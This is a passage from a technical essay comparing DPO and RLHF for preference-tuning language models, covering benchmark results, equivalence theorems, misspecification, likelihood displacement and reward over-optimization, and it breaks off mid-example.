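Ivison and colleagues ran a closer comparison on general abilities. They started with a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, then applied DPO and PPO using the same labeled pairs from each of five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks, a small but statistically significant difference. It scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but lower by 2.5 in truthfulness. The PPO models were also far more likely to work through math problems step by step.

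The choice of data made a much larger difference. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 different datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's ratings for separate qualities averaged into one score. The worst came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on responses, and training on it greatly lowered the model's safety scores.

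DPO differs from PPO in two ways that are easy to confuse. It fits the policy without a separate reward model, and it usually trains offline. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated the two by using the IPO loss in both arms of their experiment. The offline arm trained on a fixed set of pairs. In the online arm, the current policy wrote the responses, and a preference model trained on the same fixed set ranked them. On four open datasets, online training generally gave better responses at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were higher. The result is stronger because the researchers had tuned the offline runs more extensively.

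In tests, neither the greater variety of the online data nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly explained the gap, and larger policies did not close it. Offline training did improve when it used responses similar to those the starting policy would write. The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which response of a pair people preferred, yet they wrote worse responses. These results suggest that much of DPO's disadvantage comes from training on a fixed dataset, which is a separate decision from dropping the reward model.

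### Comparisons among the variants

New variants usually came with evidence that they beat DPO, but their training stages and settings also differed. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight methods using the same procedure, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. In the main experiments, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, originally had no β, so the researchers added one.

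ORPO's single stage hurt its performance. An eight-billion-parameter base model trained with the original version of ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark that corrects for length. When a separate supervised stage came first and training then used only the preference part of ORPO's loss, the win rate was 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%.

Seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90% and 93% on an easy task, summarizing Reddit posts with a three-billion-parameter model. Differences appeared with larger models and harder prompts. The table gives the best results for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests where a language model judges the responses. The uncertainty is roughly two points either way.

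| Method | Type of loss | Score in the loss | ArenaHard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | Policy probability only | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | Odds | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | Ratio to reference model | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | Ratio to reference model | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Ratio to reference model | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Ratio to reference model | 15.2% |
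| NCA | Pointwise | Ratio to reference model | 15.1% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Odds | 13.5% |

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down separately. All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, and the same happened with Mistral 7B. With the three-billion-parameter model, the two groups overlapped. Using an odds ratio as the score instead of a ratio to the reference model made no consistent difference.

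Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve their order. The DPO derivation gives another reason to expect problems with pointwise losses, since only differences between implicit rewards have a fixed meaning when β log Z is unknown. At the target in the three-response example, B has an implicit reward of −0.31, even though people usually prefer it to A. A pointwise loss given only that pair would push B's score above zero and move the policy away from the target, which a pairwise loss would not do.

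The reference model seems to matter little, which is more awkward for the derivation. The argument that DPO solves the RLHF problem depends on π_ref, yet methods without it did just as well. This may be because every method started from the same kind of supervised model and took small steps, which keeps a policy fairly close to its start even without a penalty. When the supervised stage used only 1% to 5% of its data, the two pairwise methods with a reference model, DPO and IPO, had the advantage.

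### Where DPO stands now

DPO has become one of several training stages. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists separate public checkpoints for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. According to Lambert, Liquid AI followed a similar order for LFM2 in November 2025, with a length-corrected version of DPO and data that it partly refreshed during training. Olmo 3, released the same month, was trained with DPO on written-out reasoning after supervised fine-tuning. For Nemotron 3, in December 2025, NVIDIA combined DPO with a second classification loss and used data scored by a reward model that writes out its judgments. Some of these pipelines therefore use a separate scorer again, but to prepare the dataset rather than to guide the policy during training.

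Synthetic preferences are now the norm, and developers have found simpler ways to make them. For Olmo 3, the preferred responses came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. The idea is that the quality gap within a pair matters more than which models wrote the responses. Tülu 3's developers had earlier favored including some responses from the model being trained, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding about data close to the starting policy.

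In the 2026 lecture, Lambert describes DPO as a way to get a solid model but not the best one. Lambert says it works well when the training data comes from many teacher models, as with Olmo, but may help less in cleaner pipelines. Most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Reasoning models have also made it necessary to invest in reinforcement learning infrastructure, and Lambert expects this to keep reinforcement learning ahead of DPO in preference tuning too.

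### What the formulation contributed

The formulation shaped the invention of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues describe the mapping from rewards to optimal policies as their key insight, and the DPO loss follows from it in a few lines. They also cite a practical reason for seeking a new method, the difficulty of reinforcement learning.

Someone thinking in terms of explicit rewards could still have reached the same loss by choosing a reward model whose output is β log(π/π_ref) and fitting it to comparisons as usual. The closed form and the method of fitting rewards to comparisons were both available by 2019. The four-year delay suggests that the step was not obvious to people who thought of the reward and the policy as separate networks. But for most of that time, few people outside large companies were tuning language models on preferences, so few people might have noticed it.

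Other methods also avoided reinforcement learning. Lambert considers SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) the first modern one, but it did not catch on, so being simpler than PPO was evidently not enough to make a method popular. DPO may have benefited from the promise that users could keep the RLHF objective without reinforcement learning, but Lambert attributes SLiC-HF's lack of adoption to a combination of factors and warns that the causes in such histories are hard to separate.

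Cost explains most of DPO's spread. A small team could train Zephyr in an afternoon, with simple code and without paying annotators. Synthetic data would have helped PPO as well, and Xwin-LM was trained with PPO on AI feedback at about the same time as Zephyr. The 70-billion-parameter Xwin-LM won 95.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 90.6% for the much smaller Zephyr. Everyone had access to the same derivation, yet the organizations that could afford reinforcement learning largely kept using it, as one would expect if budgets rather than ways of thinking determined who adopted DPO.

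The variants of DPO are stronger evidence that the formulation influenced research. To someone who sees preference learning as a classification loss, changing the loss is an obvious next experiment, and many researchers tried it. Yet in Ivison and colleagues' tests, the choice between DPO and PPO changed the average score by 0.7 points, while the choice of dataset changed it by as much as 9.5. Lambert also considers the algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. The formulation may have drawn researchers' attention to the loss because it showed that part of the problem most clearly. But changing the loss can also be about the easiest project to choose, since it takes a one-line edit and a few hours of testing. The popularity of the variants alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

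The formulation is least responsible for the habit of training on fixed datasets. Z cancels for any two responses to the same prompt, including two just written by the current policy, so the derivation doesn't require old data. Rafailov and colleagues begin their outline of the method by sampling responses from the reference model and asking people to compare them. They then add that, in practice, one would like to reuse public datasets rather than collect new comparisons.

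## When direct preference optimization and RLHF give the same answer

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO trains a model on human preferences "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". The claim about generality depends on the correspondence between rewards and policies, which is complete only if the policy can be any distribution, and no neural network can represent every distribution.

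Later descriptions often repeated the claim but said little about the condition attached to it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the DPO loss from the target distribution in a few substitutions and describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents the rearranged formula for the reward as a theorem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long tutorial, states that DPO's main downside is that it can learn only from preference data, though a footnote adds that standard DPO is not robust to over-optimization. The algebra in these accounts is correct, but it describes one ideal policy and does not establish whether two training runs on real networks end at the same policy.

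### The theorem and its proof

Swamy and colleagues answered it in 2025 with a theorem that has three premises.

1. **Matching families.** The explicit reward model can express exactly those rewards that correspond to some policy in the policy family.
2. **Exact optimization.** Both methods fit the same comparisons with the same loss, and every stage of training reaches its optimum, which is unique.
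3. **Realizability.** The policy that would fit the comparisons best, among all possible distributions, belongs to the policy family.

Under these premises, RLHF and DPO return the same policy. The proof is short. RLHF's first stage and DPO minimize the same loss over the same set of scores, so they find the same scores. The fitted reward r̂ is therefore β log(π_DPO/π_ref), up to a constant. RLHF's second stage then looks for the policy closest, in reverse KL, to the target distribution for r̂. But that target is proportional to

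π_ref exp(r̂/β) = π_ref × (π_DPO/π_ref) = π_DPO.

The second stage therefore optimizes toward the policy that DPO has already found, and it can reach that policy because the policy family contains it.

Swamy and colleagues need the third premise because they match rewards to plain log probabilities, without the reference model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead matches rewards to DPO's implicit rewards. The two methods then perform equally well even when neither family contains the true answer, since both make the same error.

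The theorem holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong or there is little data. Swamy and colleagues consider the model unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters, but a wrong model affects both methods equally. With few comparisons, several policies may fit the data equally well. RLHF and DPO then have the same set of optimal policies but are not guaranteed to reach the same one.

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes exact optimization, which no real training run achieves. PPO can stop well short of its optimum, and developers usually stop DPO after about an epoch. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues that the unavoidable constraints of optimization can obscure DPO's link to RLHF. It rederives DPO from a Gaussian estimation problem, so the justification no longer depends on RLHF.

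### Models that cannot express the answer

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true answer. Shi and colleagues asked which method performs better under each kind of misspecification, given unlimited data and exact optimization. They scored policies by J, the KL-regularized objective computed with the true reward. They also considered online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to new pairs that people or a scorer must label during training.

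| Reward family contains the true reward | Policy family contains the true optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not, even online |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF may not |
| No | No, and the families match | RLHF and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one family is larger | Either method can win |

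RLHF does better in the second row because its last stage maximizes J directly over the policies that the network can express. DPO minimizes a classification loss, and the policy with the lowest loss may not have the highest J. In the third row, RLHF passes the errors of a poor reward model on to the policy, while DPO doesn't use a separate reward model.

Shi and colleagues think the second row is more common. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy generates one token at a time. Its probability for the next token has to reflect the rewards of every response that could follow, weighted by how likely the reference model is to generate each one. The policy is therefore harder to learn than the reward, even for networks of the same size.

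Their experiments are small, but the results are consistent with the table. They used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and treated a public harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO beat RLHF.

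They also found that RLHF can have a lower error than DPO when data is limited. In a constructed two-token task, the true reward depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons, a reward model trained with a penalty that favors sparse solutions has an error of order √(k log d/n), ignoring smaller factors, whereas DPO's error is at least of order d/n. This is consistent with the theorem, because the sparsity penalty gives the two methods different losses. Once n exceeds roughly d²/(k log d), the bound for DPO drops below the one for RLHF, and the result no longer shows an advantage for RLHF.

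### An example in which training lowers the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how bad the outcome in the second row can be. They describe DPO as a projection onto the implicit rewards that the policy family can express. DPO picks the reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true preferences, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. These weights don't matter if the family contains the true reward, but they can determine the result if it doesn't.

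Their example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It can therefore raise the probability of the best response only by lowering that of the middle one, and vice versa.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. People prefer the middle one, so DPO raises θ until the implicit rewards of these two differ by 1, which happens near θ = 1/β. This also lowers the probability of the best response. The table gives the result at β = 1 for three kinds of dataset, along with the policy that maximizes J.

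| Training | θ | Best, middle, worst | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly middle against worst | 1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, mostly best against middle | −0.5 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, mostly best against worst | −2 | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 0.66, 0.09, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

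In the second row, even with honest labels, unlimited data and exact optimization, DPO makes the middle response seven times as likely as the best one and leaves the average reward lower than before training. The fourth row has a higher average reward than RLHF but a lower J, because the policy has moved further from the reference model than the reward justifies. A separate reward model would learn all three rewards from any of these datasets, as long as there were enough of the rarer comparisons to measure.

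A policy with one parameter is far simpler than a real language model, which has billions. But a real model also has far more possible responses than parameters, so Gopalan and colleagues expect misspecification to be normal. Their example proves that DPO can fail in this way, but not that it often does.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, uses the fact that many different rewards lead RLHF to the same policy when that policy stays close to the reference model. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of the best and middle responses does not change θ. AuxDPO adds an extra variable to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, and uses a penalty to confine these variables to changes that would not affect the RLHF policy. Here the variables can add 1.5 to the best and middle responses. The policy's own implicit rewards then need to be only +0.5 and −0.5, so θ is −0.5/β whichever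 pairs are most common in the data. At β = 1 this has the correct sign but is only half of the true optimum, because the derivation assumes a large β.

Gopalan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in biology, history and law. When they trained on part of the benchmark, the gap was smaller, with 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. These gains agree with the theory but can't confirm it alone, because AuxDPO's free variable for each response might also help by absorbing bad labels.

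### Responses missing from the data

A dataset covers a response if it contains enough comparisons to determine that response's reward. Suppose the data for the running example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, compares only A and B. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when B is 1.63 times as likely as A, whatever the probability of C. A policy that answers C 99% of the time can therefore have the same loss as one that barely changes C's probability, even though the first policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 1.54.

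An explicit reward model's output for C is also a guess. But if its outputs stay between 0 and 2, RLHF can raise the probability of C to 53% at most, because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, which would include C. The policy that answers C 99% of the time has an implicit reward for C about 6.5 higher than for A. A reward model with outputs between 0 and 2 can't represent that gap, so the two families no longer match.

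In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general result. As Swamy and colleagues summarize it, offline methods such as DPO and IPO need broader coverage than online RLHF because they can't otherwise keep the policy near the reference model. This coverage condition limits how many times more likely any policy in the family can make a response than the reference model does. Language models easily fail it because they give most possible responses a tiny probability.

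The result doesn't show whether training would produce a bad policy. Gopalan and colleagues point out that Song's counterexample is a policy whose implicit reward is nearly right on average, and that DPO might never return it. Training starts at the reference model, and a network with a separate score for each response would not change C's score if C never appeared in the data. Real networks share parameters among responses, so training on A and B can change C's score too.

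*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes how, when the family of rewards is restricted, DPO can wrongly extrapolate high rewards to responses outside the dataset, which shifts probability to them from responses inside it. A large β prevents this but also keeps the policy from learning much. The paper's method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty. This penalizes large increases over the reference probability more heavily than KL does, so χPO can use a smaller β.

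Good coverage isn't enough either. The reference model in Gopalan's example gives every response a probability of one third, so no policy can make any response more than three times as likely, yet DPO still lowers the reward. Poor coverage also doesn't fully explain why DPO does worse in practice. Swamy and colleagues note that adding to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh samples has narrowed the gap to online methods but not closed it.

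### Near-certain preferences

The Bradley–Terry model converts a preference probability p into a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). A preference of 99% gives a gap of 4.6, and a unanimous preference gives an infinite gap. The target distribution multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(gap/β). If the gap is infinite, the rejected response has zero probability under the target however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect.

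Azar and colleagues identified this problem in 2023, the year that DPO appeared. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they also observed that the learned reward had been an important source of regularization, and that without it DPO may drift toward policies that always give the same response. The problem can arise even when people disagree. A response that people prefer 80% of the time has a 51% chance of winning three out of three comparisons, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) treats deterministic preferences as the usual case.

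Here the exact optimum in the theorem doesn't exist for either RLHF or DPO. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, both for a separate reward model and for DPO, so the result depends on when training stops. But in RLHF, a developer can stop training the reward model at a gap of 5, inspect it, and then use β to choose how far the policy should move. In DPO, a single training run determines both the gap and how far the policy moves. Raising β reduces the policy's movement for a given gap, but a larger gap still lowers the loss.

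IPO, Azar and colleagues' method, replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with a response's chance of being preferred to a random alternative. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) draw that alternative from the reference model. The chance can't exceed 1, so the penalty is always weighed against a finite reward. If everyone prefers C to B and B to A, the chances are 0.90 for C, 0.65 for B and 0.25 for A, counting a tie as half a win. The best policy then gives C a probability of 29% at β = 1 and 89% at β = 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry reward, it gives C 100% at both values.

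IPO belongs to a wider family of objectives. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that replacing the preference probability with its log odds gives DPO's optimum, but only if the Bradley–Terry model holds. It also cites a test on an artificial choice problem in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. Researchers who use IPO to avoid overfitting lose the equivalence with standard RLHF, because IPO has a different optimum.

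### A reference model that opposes the preference

The most recent challenge concerns reference models that strongly favor the wrong response. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, while their rewards are still 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the target probabilities are 0.41, 0.50 and 0.09. RLHF more than quadruples C's probability, but B is still 5.5 times as likely, although people prefer C to B 73% of the time. C becomes more likely than B only when β is below about 0.37.

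Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a theorem on this case. The RLHF optimum favors the preferred response y_w over the rejected response y_l only if

log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

For C and B, the left side is −2.71 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for every pair in the data. They argue that otherwise RLHF converges to a policy that favors B, while DPO keeps shifting its policy toward C.

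The condition correctly describes when the RLHF optimum agrees with people's choices, but it doesn't determine whether DPO agrees with RLHF. To show that the methods diverge, Yang and colleagues raise C's probability slightly above the RLHF optimum and find that the DPO loss falls. The loss does fall if every label favors C, but in that case it falls for any reference model, including one that satisfies the condition. If 73% of the labels favor C and 27% favor B, as the rewards imply, DPO ends with B 5.5 times as likely as C, just as RLHF does. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response is more likely at the optimum. The divergence therefore comes from one-sided labels, the problem Azar and colleagues had already described.

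A developer who expects preference training to make the preferred response the more likely one may still be disappointed with either method. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset failed the condition for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters and β = 0.1. The log ratio of the reference probabilities had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average correction from the reward was only 0.20.

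Both numbers should be interpreted with care. The probability of a whole response shrinks with every token, so a preferred response can be far less likely than a rejected one simply because it is longer. A correction of 0.20 at β = 0.1 implies an average reward gap of 0.02, and under the Bradley–Terry model people would then choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. The scores were probably on a different scale. A realistic scale would lower the failure rate, but many pairs would still fail because the spread is so wide.

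Yang and colleagues' method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss so that the policy must favor the preferred response more strongly. They tested it with reference models they had deliberately made worse by training them on rejected responses. When they used 20% of the data for this training, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.2% and CPO's was 27.6%. With 40%, the rates were 16.0% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that a bad reference model hurts DPO, but it doesn't show that DPO departs from RLHF, because the experiment had no RLHF arm and the KL penalty would have held an RLHF policy near the same bad model.

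### Which limits belong to DPO

A defender of DPO could reply that no method finds the ideal policy with finite data and a finite network, so these results count against preference training in general. That is true of some of the results. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for overfitting in all methods that rely on the Bradley–Terry model, including RLHF. An opposing reference model also shifts the optima of DPO and RLHF in the same direction, while a poor reward model harms only RLHF.

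The reply also covers a criticism by Hu and colleagues, who prove that DPO, IPO and a broad class of similar losses can't improve a policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where that model was already ideal. The exact RLHF objective has the same limitation. If the reference model already gave A, B and C the ideal probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, RLHF at β = 1 would still move them to about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, because any difference in reward shifts more probability toward the responses with higher reward.

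The reply fails when the policy family lacks the optimum or the data leaves out some responses. With an accurate reward and exact optimization, RLHF can't lower the average reward below the reference model's. The reference model's J equals its average reward because its penalty is zero. The best policy in the family has a J at least that high, and its average reward is at least its J because the penalty is never negative. This argument holds for any family that includes the reference model, even the one-parameter family in which DPO lowered the reward from 1.00 to 0.85. The guarantee depends on the quality of the reward model, but DPO has no such guarantee. A team with a good reward model and the compute to sample from its policy therefore has a mathematical reason to choose RLHF, apart from any habit of thinking in rewards.

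Two proposed repairs address the same flaw in the DPO loss but differ in whether they keep its derivation from RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues treat RLHF's solution as the right answer and add variables to DPO to move it toward that solution. Hu and colleagues drop the implicit reward and the link to RLHF, and design losses, called EXPO, to meet requirements they state directly, such as leaving a good reference model alone.

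## Failures that the policy formulation made hard to see

During a DPO run, the loss can fall and the share of correctly ranked pairs can rise while the policy gets worse. One such failure is likelihood displacement, in which the responses that people preferred become less likely as training proceeds. Another is over-optimization, in which further training lowers the quality of the policy's responses. Researchers described both in detail only after DPO was widely used. The formulation may well have made these failures harder to notice, because DPO users have no separate reward against which to check the policy.

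### How a preferred response loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. Suppose the data is a single pair in which someone preferred C to B. The table compares the reference model with two policies that have the same loss at β = 1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
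| Displaced | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Intended | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

In the displaced policy, C's log ratio is −0.29 and B's is −1.79. The difference of 1.50 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.20, even though C has become less likely and the average reward has halved. The probability that B and C lost has gone to A, the worst response, which doesn't appear in the data. Every policy that makes C three times as likely as B has the same loss.

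The loss allows this outcome but doesn't cause it alone. If each response had its own score, C's probability would always rise, so displacement depends on the parameters that responses share. Suppose A is "Yes", B is "Never" and C is "No", and training can only shift the model along a line from denial to assent, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Raising "No" relative to "Never" means shifting toward assent, which raises "Yes" most. By the time the loss reaches 0.20, "Yes" has a probability of 97% and "No" has 2%.

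### Experiments on displacement

In February 2024, Pal and colleagues published the earliest report that later work cites of DPO making preferred responses less likely. According to *MaPPO* (2025), they and Tajwar and colleagues showed analytically and in experiments that the expected DPO gradient often has this effect. Pal's group suspected that the cause was pairs whose two responses differ by only a few words. Their method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty to keep the preferred response from becoming less likely.

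Rafailov and three coauthors replied in *From r to Q* (2024) that the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is to be expected. Developers often prepare the reference model by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble its own samples. The average of log(π/π_ref) over them is then roughly −KL(π_ref‖π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once π differs from π_ref. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

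The exact solution can also make a preferred response less likely. For example, the target distribution at β = 0.5 makes B less likely, although people usually prefer B to A (but not to C). A fall in a preferred response's probability therefore doesn't prove that something is wrong, because that depends on which responses become more likely.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called displacement benign if the responses that gained probability were as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they were much worse. In their simplest experiment, they trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement also occurred without any earlier fine-tuning, so the explanation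 in *From r to Q* can't cover every case.

In their main experiment, they took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell similarly on test prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because the researchers trained the models only to refuse.

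The cause that they propose is similarity between the two responses as the model represents them. The DPO gradient shows why similarity matters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l). A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so it changes log π(y_w) in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l.

This is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and g_l is sufficiently longer. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similar form, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

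CHES = s_w·s_l − ‖s_w‖².

Here s_w and s_l are the sums of the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors from which it computes each next token, over the preferred and rejected responses. When the researchers trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the probability of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of differing words, which Pal had suspected as the cause, did not predict the falls.

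Training on pairs filtered by a length-corrected CHES score raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. But the main run kept only 5% of the pairs, and refusal rates dropped again when the researchers kept more than about 15%. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less. Training on human-labeled responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many ordinary runs.

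### Later work on displacement

More recent papers mainly explain why probability leaves the pair and where it goes. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to the shape of the logarithm. In the displaced policy above, taking 0.01 from B widens the gap between the log probabilities by 0.22, while giving 0.01 to C widens it by only 0.06. Once the rejected response is rare, taking probability from it reduces the loss more than giving the same amount to the preferred response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related "squeezing effect", identified by Ren and Sutherland, in which pushing down rejected responses moves probability from the alternatives to outputs that the model already favored. MaPPO pushes the rejected response down less strongly to limit this effect.

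*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an unusually complete record of one training run of GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Epoch | Log probability of preferred responses | Log probability of rejected responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

After 1,000 epochs, a typical preferred response was more than 10²⁶ times less likely than after the first. Few developers train for that long, but the likelihood fell at every recorded point, and a log of the gap alone would have shown steady improvement. Displacement remains an open problem, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue for methods of this kind.

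### Over-optimization with and without a reward model

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as a regime in which raising a proxy reward lowers the true reward. In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of the effect. Measuring true reward with human labelers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

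The proxy score kept rising with optimization, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref),

with a and b fitted to each setup. This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), beyond which further movement from the reference model does harm. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

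DPO can still overoptimize, even though it trains no separate proxy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on summarizing Reddit posts, using three model sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. In place of a gold score, they had GPT-4 compare the policy's summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of an epoch and then declined. Gao's formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. IPO and the larger models were less prone to overoptimization.

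Researchers could not see the problem in the ordinary training metrics. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to the loss or to how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs. For IPO, accuracy and win rate rose together only because larger models did better on both. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also plotted win rates against the fall in the implicit reward of preferred responses and found the same hump, with win rates first rising and then falling as displacement increased.

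They trace the decline to responses missing from the data, whose probability the DPO loss does not determine. In RLHF, over-optimization occurs when the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. In DPO, the same network defines both the policy and the reward, so if the reward generalizes incorrectly to new responses, the policy also gives those responses the wrong probability.

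### Chi-squared preference optimization

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty to remedy over-optimization. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from relying on reward estimates that the data doesn't support. χPO replaces DPO's implicit reward, β log z, with β(z + log z), where z is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). It also clips extreme differences between the scores of the two responses in a preference pair.

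For a broad class of penalties, the reward equals β times the derivative of the penalty function at z, plus a constant. The KL penalty contributes log z and the chi-squared penalty contributes z. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give a response zero probability, and the reward then can't be recovered from the policy. Keeping some of the KL penalty prevents this.

If rewards span a range of R, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as before. With χPO, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

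An example from the same paper shows the effect. A prompt has four possible responses: an ordinary one with reward 0.5, a rare good one with reward 1, and two bad ones with reward 0, one rare and one common. A dataset of ten comparisons omits both rare responses about 12% of the time. When that happens, training may settle on the wrong reward function if the only two candidates differ in which rare response is the good one. The table gives the resulting policies at β = 0.1.

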